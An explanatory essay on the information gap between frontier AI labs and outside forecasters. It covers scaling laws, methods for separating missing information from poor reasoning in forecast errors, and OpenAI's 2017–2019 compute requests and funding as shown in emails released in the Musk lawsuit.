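# What AI labs knew about their scaling plans, and what outside forecasters did not

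## What insiders could know that outside forecasters could not

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, and many outsiders try to forecast how fast those models will improve. In 2022, 169 forecasters took part in a four-month tournament that asked, among other things, how AI would score on standard tests in the coming years. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August, but that date became public only in March 2023, when the company announced the model and published the *GPT-4 System Card*.

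The contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. The subjects, listed in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, ranged from bioweapons and renewable energy to AI. Forecasters in those years, in the XPT and elsewhere, mostly expected slower progress on AI tests than occurred. They could hardly have allowed for GPT-4, a model they had never heard of, but a good deal was public by then, including the formula that OpenAI's researchers used to extrapolate from small models to large ones. To judge how much of the error came from missing information and how much from poor use of public information, one first has to know what the companies, which people in the field call frontier labs,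 were able to keep secret, and for how long.

### Compute, benchmarks and scaling laws

Training a language model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, approximates it as six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, took about four million times as many. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would need around 400,000 years to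 do the operations used to train Grok 4.

Labs run thousands of specialised chips at once, and the chips are expensive. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, counting energy and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Acquiring that hardware cost about $800 million. The larger figure matters more for planning, because somebody has to pay for the whole cluster before the run can start. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

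Construction adds to the lead time, since a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as Seattle, takes roughly two years to build. A lab therefore has to decide on much of its hardware years before training on it, and its schedule of future capacity is its compute roadmap. Anthropic's schedule runs into the next decade. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing, including $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts only between 2028 and 2031.

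Forecasters usually predict results on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method, so people can use it to compare models and measure progress. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 75.2% for the best earlier system. A forecaster might have to predict the best MMLU score at the end of a given year.

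A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. The error is the loss: for each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over many tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of very different sizes and found that, when a lab divides its compute well between model size and data,

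L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the way the text is cut into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% on the right token. With ten times the compute the loss is 2.67. With a thousand times the compute it is 2.12, and the typical probability is 12%. That is a meagre return on a thousandfold outlay, but a very regular one.

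The formula cannot hold forever, because no text is perfectly predictable. Later versions add a floor that the loss approaches but never crosses, L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the law as a local empirical fit, with slopes that differ between experimental settings. Loss is also different from a benchmark score, so a forecaster who knew next year's loss to two decimal places would still have to work out the corresponding MMLU score.

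### Four kinds of private knowledge

The information gap is the difference between what people inside and outside the labs know on the same date. The disclosure lag is the time from when people inside a lab learn a fact to when it becomes public. This lag varies widely between budgets, research beliefs, finished models and methods.

Labs can hide budgets and hardware orders most easily when they sign them. Once construction begins, Epoch AI can date a site from local permits or satellite images of land clearing, and can estimate its power from the cooling equipment, though that estimate can be off by a factor of two. An outsider today may therefore learn of a large site a year or more before a lab trains on it. But even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it and how much, as Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch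 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates Google DeepMind's computing capacity at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one Nvidia chip. Training runs are easier to hide than buildings, and Anthropic called them "far easier to conceal than missile silos" in a post that Quartz (2026) reported.

These methods would have helped much less in 2022, because trackers are most likely to miss small sites. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, with less than 1/250 of the computing power planned for its site at Abilene, Texas.

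Someone who knew a lab's budget could forecast its spending and training compute for as long as the contracts ran. This knowledge would help only indirectly in forecasting capabilities. If an outsider expects compute to grow 2.5-fold a year and it grows fivefold, the outsider's figure is too low by a factor of 16 after four years. By Kaplan's exponent, the model's loss would then be 13% lower than the outsider expected. How much that improves the model's capabilities depends on the benchmark.

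Labs don't have to disclose their research beliefs about whether scaling will work, so these can stay private for years. OpenAI's internal emails about its plans date back to at least July 2017, but the public first read them much later, during a lawsuit. Labs also published much of what they believed. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that they expected larger language models to perform better, and they published the scaling exponents. Outsiders could not see how much money a lab's leaders would spend based on that expectation. Knowing this would have improved forecasts of spending several years ahead, beyond contracts already signed.

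Access to a finished but unreleased model is most useful for forecasting the next year, because an insider can run the benchmark on it. Such secrets have lasted for months. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck counts about seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before it answers). The two figures are not quite comparable, because the count for o1 starts in November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed. It therefore measures the age of a research result rather than how long a finished model went unreleased.

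Competition has since shortened this lag. Anthropic published evaluation results for its Mythos model a month after it began using the model internally, before any general release. The lag could grow again if one company pulled clearly ahead, for example because its own models were speeding up its research. Buck thinks that company would be under less pressure to release its models.

Unpublished methods change how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute, data and training method. Buck says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute for bigger models, which left too little for training on more text. The Chinchilla laws corrected this, and Buck thinks they would have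 been useful for predicting progress.

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, is a rough guide to how long methods stay exclusive. In cybersecurity, that gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026. The guide is only rough because developers of open-weight models often train them on the outputs of stronger closed models, which narrows the performance gap without passing on the method. These developers also have less compute, which widens the gap.

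Knowing a lab's methods helps a forecaster most when the trend is about to change. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, Epoch AI's composite index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. An outsider who extrapolated the earlier trend in early 2024 had at best heard rumours of what OpenAI was working on.

### Plans, beliefs and results

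An insider can know that a lab plans a large training run, believe that the run will work, or know that it has worked. These support very different forecasts, but people who talk about what the labs "knew" tend to confuse them.

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 went from plan to belief to result. The plan came first, when OpenAI decided on the run and obtained the hardware. Shortly after the run started, its researchers fitted a scaling law with a floor to smaller models, each trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code. They used no partial results from the run. Their prediction was a belief, though an unusually well-supported one. It became a result when training ended and the loss landed close to the curve. OpenAI therefore had a good estimate of GPT-4's loss for some part of the run before August 2022. Frontier runs last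 months, and Epoch AI estimates that they stop making economic sense beyond about nine months.

The estimate of what the model could do was weaker. Before training finished, the researchers also registered predictions for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI cited this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. So early in the run, an insider at OpenAI had better data than outsiders but still had to forecast most of what they were asked about.

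Plans also change. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January. Anyone who trusted the earlier schedule would have been wrong by at least six weeks. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, cut one planned Texas site from seven buildings to as few as three. Still, the people who make a plan are in a position to carry it out, whereas outsiders who forecast the size of next year's largest run have to guess what someone inside the lab will decide.

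Beliefs are harder to count as information. Someone at OpenAI might read the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues and conclude that a model a hundred times larger is worth the money, while a reader elsewhere is unconvinced. If the OpenAI employee had also seen unpublished experiments, access partly explains the difference. If not, the two readers drew different conclusions from the same evidence.

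### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone who works at a frontier lab or has regular access to its confidential plans and results. An outside forecaster predicts AI progress from public information. Some insiders are not lab employees. OpenAI began recruiting external experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month training ended, and eventually engaged more than 50. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, received several early versions, but it could not train them further and did not have the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI also recruited forecasters with strong track records to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect the race between labs. All these people knew about GPT-4 before the public did. Suppliers can also have inside knowledge. Forlini reported that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it computing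 capacity and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its needs.

Lab employees do not know everything their company knows, because labs compartmentalize information. Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. "What OpenAI knew" is therefore a poor description of what any given OpenAI employee knew.

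Employees of one lab are outsiders to the others. Someone at Anthropic in the autumn of 2022 had no right of access to GPT-4 and had to rely on plentiful gossip or on inference from Anthropic's own models. Such inference is often decent, because American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but it can also fail. OpenAI was at first secretive about training models with reinforcement learning to reason in text, the approach behind o1, and Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about it.

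## How to tell missing information from poor reasoning

When a forecaster predicts too low a score while a lab is keeping a secret, the secret may explain all of the error, some of it or none. A counterfactual test can help show which, by estimating how much smaller the error would have been if the forecaster had known the hidden fact and updated on it as a careful reasoner would.

### The counterfactual test

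Suppose the best score on some benchmark is 50, and an outsider has to predict the best score three years from now. (These numbers are invented.) Public data show that scores have risen by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, but the outsider thinks the trend is about to flatten and expects only 4 points per tenfold increase. They also guess that the largest training run will be 10 times the size of today's largest, so they predict 54. But a lab has already ordered the hardware for a run 100 times the size of today's largest, and its model scores 75, which is 21 points above the forecast.

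If the outsider had known about the order, the forecast would have been 58, because a hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps at 4 points each. By this estimate, not knowing about the order accounts for 4 of the 21 points of error. Another 12 come from misreading the trend, since someone who knew about the order and allowed the full 10 points a step would have forecast 70. A careful insider would also have missed the last 5.

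The weak point is that someone has to decide what a careful reasoner would have concluded. Perhaps there were good reasons at the time to expect the trend to flatten. The economist Roy Webb set a useful standard in his 1987 paper *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*. He argued that a critic who says forecasters wasted information has to identify the information and show that they had it when they made the forecast.

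Economists have run tests of this kind on real errors. In the early 1980s the forward market, where traders agree today on the price of currency for later delivery, kept underpredicting the dollar, and some observers concluded that the market was irrational. Lewis (1989), in *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange*, simulated traders who reasoned ideally but did not know at first that a tightening of the US money market would last. They learned this by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The simulated traders underpredicted the dollar by about half as much as the real market did. The other half needs another explanation, which may or may not be irrationality.

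### The Bias, Information, Noise model

Lewis needed a theory of how the dollar moves, but in *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a method that needs only forecasts and outcomes. They introduce it with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should give two heads a probability of 0.25. One who has seen the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These forecasts vary with the outcome, and this useful variation is information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 0.36 before any toss. This error has a constant direction and is called bias. Another forecaster hears the results of two tosses without realising that one of them is not part of the game, and says 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise.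 Over many rounds these forecasts average 0.25, so there is no bias. But their variance is 0.1875 and their covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625, so the difference of 0.125 is noise.

Real events don't come with a list of tosses, so the model uses a hidden quantity, Z\*, which stands for the sum of all the signals that bear on an event, including signals that do not exist yet. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Z\* follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and its mean reflects how often such events happen. The forecaster's own reading of the signals is another normal variable, Z. Then

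bias: μ = E[Z] − E[Z\*]

information: γ = Cov(Z, Z\*)

noise: δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

Information, γ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience. The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. This formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Without that assumption, nobody could separate the components, because a forecaster who knew about their noise and corrected for it perfectly would look the same as one with less information.

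To estimate bias, information and noise, a researcher takes two groups of forecasters who answered the same yes/no questions and looks for the values that best account for the forecasts and outcomes together. Roughly, bias is the gap between the average forecast and how often the events happened, information is the tendency of forecasts to vary with outcomes, and noise is the remaining scatter. Satopää and colleagues estimate these with Bayesian statistics. They start by treating all values as equally likely, then draw thousands of samples from the values that remain plausible given the data, so each estimate comes with a range. They treat the forecasters within a group as interchangeable and the questions as independent of one another. They then calculate how much each component contributes to the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome,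 which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

The model was applied to a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of participants answered questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. For forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known, removing all noise would have improved the Brier score of a typical comparison group by about 50%. Removing bias would have improved it by about 25%, and full information would have provided the remaining 25%. Superforecasters had much more information than untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32) and much less noise (0.28 against 1.02). A tutorial the organisers designed to reduce bias improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

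These proportions probably do not carry over to AI. The questions were open for at most 180 days, and most groups overestimated the chance of change, whereas AI forecasters mostly expected too little change. Published AI forecasts are also usually the median or average of a group. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2022), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A group forecast has therefore lost much of its noise, and its remaining error comes mostly from bias and missing information.

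Fitting the model to AI forecasts would require many resolved questions. The tournament comparisons used between 87 and 191. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to 965 questions to compare language models trained to forecast the news. A tournament on AI might have a dozen questions about benchmarks, and most of them ask for a number. Asking whether the score will pass 60, 70 or 80 turns one such question into three yes/no questions, but a single result settles all three, so they count for little more than one. The ideal comparison would be between insiders and outsiders who answered the same questions on the same date.

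A forecaster can lack information because a lab is hiding it, because it is in a public paper that they should have read but didn't, or because nobody knows it yet. All three lower γ in the same way, so a low γ does not by itself show that secrecy was to blame. Comparing forecasters with a group that had read everything public would help to separate unread information from hidden information.

### One secret, many errors

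If ten benchmark forecasts all turn out too low, how strongly this suggests bias depends on whether the errors were independent. If each forecast was as likely to be too high as too low, independently of the others, all ten would be too low only about once in a thousand times. But if all ten scores depended on whether one lab went ahead with one enormous training run, that single decision could make every forecast too low. In the extreme case, where the scores are perfectly correlated, forecasters without any bias would find all ten too low half the time.

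The Bias, Information, Noise model does not guard against this, because it assumes independent questions. Fitted to those ten forecasts, it would probably estimate a downward bias. The assumption was reasonable in the geopolitical tournament, because bond yields have little to do with Ebola and the average correlation between forecasts on different questions was 0.12. Satopää and colleagues warn that it may fail in macroeconomics, where many events can reflect one underlying process, and AI benchmarks look much more like macroeconomics than like the tournament's questions.

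Macroeconomists have argued for decades about whether one-sided errors show irrationality. Webb looked at the firm Wharton Econometrics' inflation forecasts from 1970 to 1984, which failed the standard test for bias. He corrected 32 of them using only the errors Wharton could have seen at the time, and the results were slightly worse than the originals. The bias was plain in hindsight, but Wharton could not have used it to improve its forecasts.

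Forecasters can make one-sided errors even when they have all the data. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) points out that professional forecasters can see interest rates but don't know the true model of how rates behave. In simulations, forecasters who updated flawlessly but began with the belief that changes in interest rates fade faster than they do made the same kinds of errors as real professionals, and they were still far from the truth after 70 years of learning. An AI forecaster who started with sensible beliefs about how quickly technologies improve could likewise forecast too low for years, even if the labs kept no secrets and the forecaster reasoned carefully, so it seems wrong to put such errors in either category.

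Two checks can help distinguish missing information from poor reasoning. The first is whether forecasters' errors shrank once a secret was out, as they should have if the secret caused them. For example, outsiders knew about GPT-4 once OpenAI had announced it. If their later forecasts were still as far below the outcomes, then either a new secret was causing the errors or they had some other cause. The second check is whether the same people made similar errors on questions unrelated to the secret. If they also underestimated the growth of solar power, it becomes more likely that they generally expect too little change, because AI labs' secrets can't explain that error.

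### Why the order of corrections matters

In the benchmark example, telling the outsider about the hardware order raised the forecast from 54 to 58, so the secret seemed to be worth 4 points. If the outsider first corrects their reading of the trend to the full 10 points per tenfold step in compute, one step gives a forecast of 60, and learning of the second step raises it to 70. The same secret now adds 10 points because the outsider understands how much each step improves the score.

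| Correction made first | Credit to the hidden fact | Credit to better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the order | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fix the trend | 10 points | 6 points |
| Average | 7 points | 9 points |

Satopää and colleagues face the same difficulty with their three components, which can be corrected in six orders. They average each component's contribution over all six, a method from cooperative game theory called the Shapley value. The averages add up to the total improvement and don't depend on which component is corrected first. This divides the credit fairly, but the 4 and the 10 behind an average of 7 are still correct for their own orders.

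Averaging also requires changing what a forecaster knows without changing how they reason, which often can't be done. An outsider who hears that a lab has ordered hardware for a hundredfold run may suspect that its researchers have seen something encouraging, and so raise their own estimate of the trend from 4 points a step to 7. The forecast then rises to 64, which is 10 points better than before, but 6 of those points come from rereading a trend that was public all along. One could credit all 10 to missing information, because the outsider would not have changed the forecast without the news, or attribute the 6 to poor reasoning, because a careful reader should not have needed the hint. Any single percentage for "missing information" depends on this kind of choice, so it is more honest to give a range.

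### The calibration test

Missing information can excuse a wrong median, the value a forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, but it is a poorer excuse for a narrow range. Outsiders knew that labs kept secrets, even if they did not know which ones, and could have widened their ranges to allow for that.

Forecasters are calibrated when events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that the events they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time. Even someone with little information can be perfectly calibrated. With more information, their forecasts would move closer to 0 and 1 and still match the frequencies. If forecasts are too extreme, the Bias, Information, Noise model counts that overconfidence as noise.

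The careful outsider in the benchmark example predicts a score of 60. If they ignore the possibility of secrets, they might use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95th percentile, which they think the score has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is then 68, and the chance of a score of 75 or more is about 1 in 700. Suppose they instead allow a 30% chance that some lab is secretly preparing the hundredfold run, which would shift the centre to 70. The median rises only to 62, but the 95th percentile rises to 75, so a score of 75 or more now has a chance of about 1 in 20. The outsider still doesn't know the secret and their median is still 13 points too low, but their forecast now honestly reflects what they don't know.

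One outcome in the far tail proves little, since 1-in-20 events do happen, but repeated ones are harder to excuse. If a forecaster gives ranges for ten independent questions and five of the outcomes land above the 95th percentile, overconfidence is a far better explanation than chance, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do this badly only about once in 16,000 times. But if the questions form two groups of five, and the scores within each group rise and fall together because they depend on the same model, a single surprise puts five outcomes in the tail at once. The chance of that happening in at least one group is about 1 in 10, so the same result would be only weak evidence against the forecaster.

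Real benchmark questions fall somewhere in between, and the number of separate surprises matters more than the number of questions. Tail outcomes in different years and from different labs would be much stronger evidence of poor reasoning, especially if the forecasters had seen their earlier misses and still kept their ranges narrow.

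## What OpenAI's internal documents show about its plans

A counterfactual test requires knowing what the lab was hiding. In OpenAI's case, people usually point to its early plan to spend heavily on compute, and an unusual amount of evidence about that plan is now public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, later sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and both sides published old emails to support their case. The most useful are in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), posted that December. More came out as exhibits in the 2026 trial.

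### The requests of 2017

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who became its chief scientist, told Musk that massive clusters of computers were worth getting but mattered less than new ideas. By 12 June 2017 he had changed his mind, writing in an update that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Previously, a lab could use a large cluster to run many experiments at once but not to speed up a single large one, so a university could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, which let them run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

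His example was Dota 2, a video game that OpenAI was training software to play. The simplest version, one player against another, already took more than 1,000 processor cores per experiment, and he expected experiments with teams of five to be at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, within one to two months. Musk replied the next day that they should find the least expensive way to stop compute from being a constraint.

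Sutskever sent a longer case on 12 July. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in hardware and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending would then have to rise exponentially every year. He thought building AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

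His argument for this was that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments. Faster hardware would let them try bigger models in the same time. Much of his evidence was public, including a Facebook paper on training one model across 256 GPUs and a Google project that had used 100 times the usual compute to design a classifier. OpenAI's private evidence was mainly that its Dota software, which beat top human players in August, kept improving as it got more compute. An outsider who followed the research could have made much of the same argument.

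The $10 billion figure came with a forecast that deep learning hardware would get ten times faster every year for four to five years. Epoch AI's growth rates for training compute and its cost imply that the training compute a dollar buys has grown only about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, another co-founder, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. That sum includes the cost of serving customers, so it is only loosely comparable to Sutskever's total. Still, OpenAI now spends $10 billion on computing about every ten weeks. Someone who believed the July email would have expected spending to climb steeply, but would have badly underestimated how far.

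### Games first, language later

Neither email proposed a large language model. The June update called self-play a key path to AGI. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so its opponent gets harder to beat as it improves. The update's only language research tried to get game-playing agents to develop a language of their own. In July, Sutskever expected the decisive algorithm to come from experiments in a competitive simulation with many agents.

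Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020, was writing down a broader version of the bet at around this time, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, in early 2026. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven things:

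- the amount of raw compute;
- the quantity of data;
- the quality and breadth of the data;
- the length of training;
- an objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting text or winning a game;
- two further conditions, both to do with keeping the calculations numerically stable.

The document is good evidence that Amodei believed early on in the importance of compute, but weak evidence that OpenAI planned to build GPT-3. People often cite it as proof that OpenAI foresaw modern language models in 2017, but Amodei told Patel that it was not about language models in particular, and that robotics and game-playing were possible directions at the time. Its date is also uncertain, because he puts it in 2017 but says that GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the GPT series, had just come out, and GPT-1 was released in June 2018. When he first saw the scaling in 2019, he gave it about a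 50% chance of continuing to work. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that he and his colleagues recognised scaling laws in 2019 and 2020.

Brockman's plan of 31 January 2018 still centred on self-play. Musk had written that day that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that over the next three years OpenAI had to build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre (probably in several versions) and the best software team. He wanted 900 staff by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. For the software, he thought Dota and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had shown that self-play was a credible path.

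Language had become more prominent in OpenAI's plans by 17 December 2018, when Sam Altman sent Musk an update. Altman first discussed Dota and robot hands, then reported fast progress on language. He hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot the following year. He also hoped that the same kind of learning would produce models that could "do hard things".

A forecaster who received the 2017 emails and Brockman's plan at the end of January 2018 should have raised their forecast of how much compute OpenAI would try to use. They would have had little reason to raise a forecast of how well models would do on written exams, and might have lowered it, because the company seemed to be using its best hardware for a video game. The emails also contain predictions about what AI would be able to do, but those are evidence of how accurate insiders were, not of what they planned.

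### The search for money

OpenAI could have afforded Sutskever's 5,000 GPUs, though with difficulty. Its tax return for 2017, one of the exhibits described in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), lists about $33 million in revenue, mostly contributions and grants. The expansion would have cost up to $18 million.

The founders also asked for far more than that. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that in June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs. After the Dota victory in August, Altman asked Nadella for about $300 million of computing at list prices, and admitted that OpenAI could fund only some of it. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* gives Microsoft's list price under an earlier deal as $1.15 per GPU-hour. At that price, $300 million would pay for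 about 30,000 GPUs for a year, or 10,000 for three years. Also in August, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis noted that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million because they feared that the data centre alone would cost that much. These sums look more like opening positions in negotiations than a plan for how much compute OpenAI would use.

Under the 2016 deal, Microsoft had sold OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, and OpenAI was using up three years' supply in half the time. Microsoft's executives calculated that the new request would cost them about $150 million and turned it down. Altman then suggested a partnership with Xbox, but the Xbox team would not cover the $35 million to $50 million that OpenAI now wanted. However, according to a court document in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, Nadella agreed to Musk's request for more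 discounted compute in 2017. Microsoft probably helped with the one-against-one match and refused to pay for the team version. OpenAI bought the computing for that version from Google.

These Microsoft executives knew things the public did not, such as how fast OpenAI was using its GPUs, and one had visited the lab, but they were still unconvinced. Kevin Scott wrote that he was "highly skeptical" of an imminent breakthrough in AGI. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing, according to the emails in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). So people can have private information about a lab's compute and still doubt that the compute will be worthwhile, at least when they have reasons of their own not to pay for it.

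Musk withheld his usual quarterly donation of $5 million in August 2017, during an argument over who would control a for-profit OpenAI. The founders discussed merging with Cerebras, a chip start-up, and considered a public sale of digital tokens. Musk wanted to make OpenAI part of Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told him in January 2018 that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not reach the scale needed to compete seriously with Google.

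A *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, describes two more attempts to raise money. In the summer of 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. Executives also discussed a "countries plan", under which governments would fund OpenAI for fear of being left out, but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious about the plan. The magazine also obtained more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI. The passages that Zvi and Tech Brew report are about safety commitments and trust in Altman, and have little bearing on compute.

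### From wish to commitment

In a March post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) says that everyone realised in early 2017 that the mission would take "billions of dollars per year", far more than they expected to raise as a nonprofit. The emails it has published from 2017 contain no such annual figure; Sutskever's $10 billion was a total. Hindsight may have made OpenAI's recollection more definite, though the *New Yorker*'s account of the government meetings suggests that Altman, at least, was already thinking in billions.

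In the published emails, the demand for billions of dollars a year came from Musk. Altman's December 2018 update mentioned a deal in progress to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, in addition to its own data centres. Altman thought the company had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk replied on 26 December that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Without a dramatic change, he put its chance of being relevant next to Google and DeepMind at 0%. Musk no longer worked with the team but still got regular updates from Altman, and the two disagreed completely about whether the plan was feasible.

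OpenAI had been looking for investors since at least August 2018, when Altman sent Musk a term sheet that advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. That July, Microsoft committed $1 billion, with an option for a second billion, in exchange for exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a licence to its technology.

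July 2019 is therefore the best date for when the scaling bet became a funded commitment, two years after Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs. By then the bet had also shifted towards language. Testifying after ChatGPT's success, Nadella said that he and Scott had chosen OpenAI because its work on large language models looked more promising than other approaches. Scott gave a more defensive reason in a June 2019 email, writing that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models.

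The claim that OpenAI "knew its roadmap" is therefore weak for 2017 and 2018. OpenAI knew what it wanted to do if it got the money, but nobody had agreed to provide it. Once Microsoft agreed, the two companies announced the deal within the month, so outsiders learned of the first billion dollars almost as soon as it was certain.

The next deal stayed secret for much longer. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, but the public learned of it only in January 2023, according to GeekWire. The whole of the XPT took place during those 22 months. By Cottier and colleagues' estimate, the full sum would have paid for GPT-4's hardware twice over. The two companies also began negotiating a further $10 billion in the summer of 2022, while the tournament was running, though The Information reported on advanced talks in October. In 2017 OpenAI had no such contract, but outsiders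 forecasting its spending in 2022 did not know that it had already signed a large one.

Even then, OpenAI had not secured funding for the long term. In October 2020, 15 months after the first Microsoft deal, Altman told Musk that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without "many billions of dollars", which he still had to raise.

### Whether Google and DeepMind made the same bet

Hardware alone does not explain why OpenAI got there before Google. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, more than 160 times as many as OpenAI. He thought that DeepMind, which Google also owned, had rented 5,000 GPUs from Brain for AlphaGo. These were a competitor's guesses, but if they are roughly right, DeepMind was willing to concentrate a lot of hardware on a single game-playing project, as OpenAI was. Amodei remembers DeepMind's StarCraft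 program, AlphaStar, as part of the same wave of scaling.

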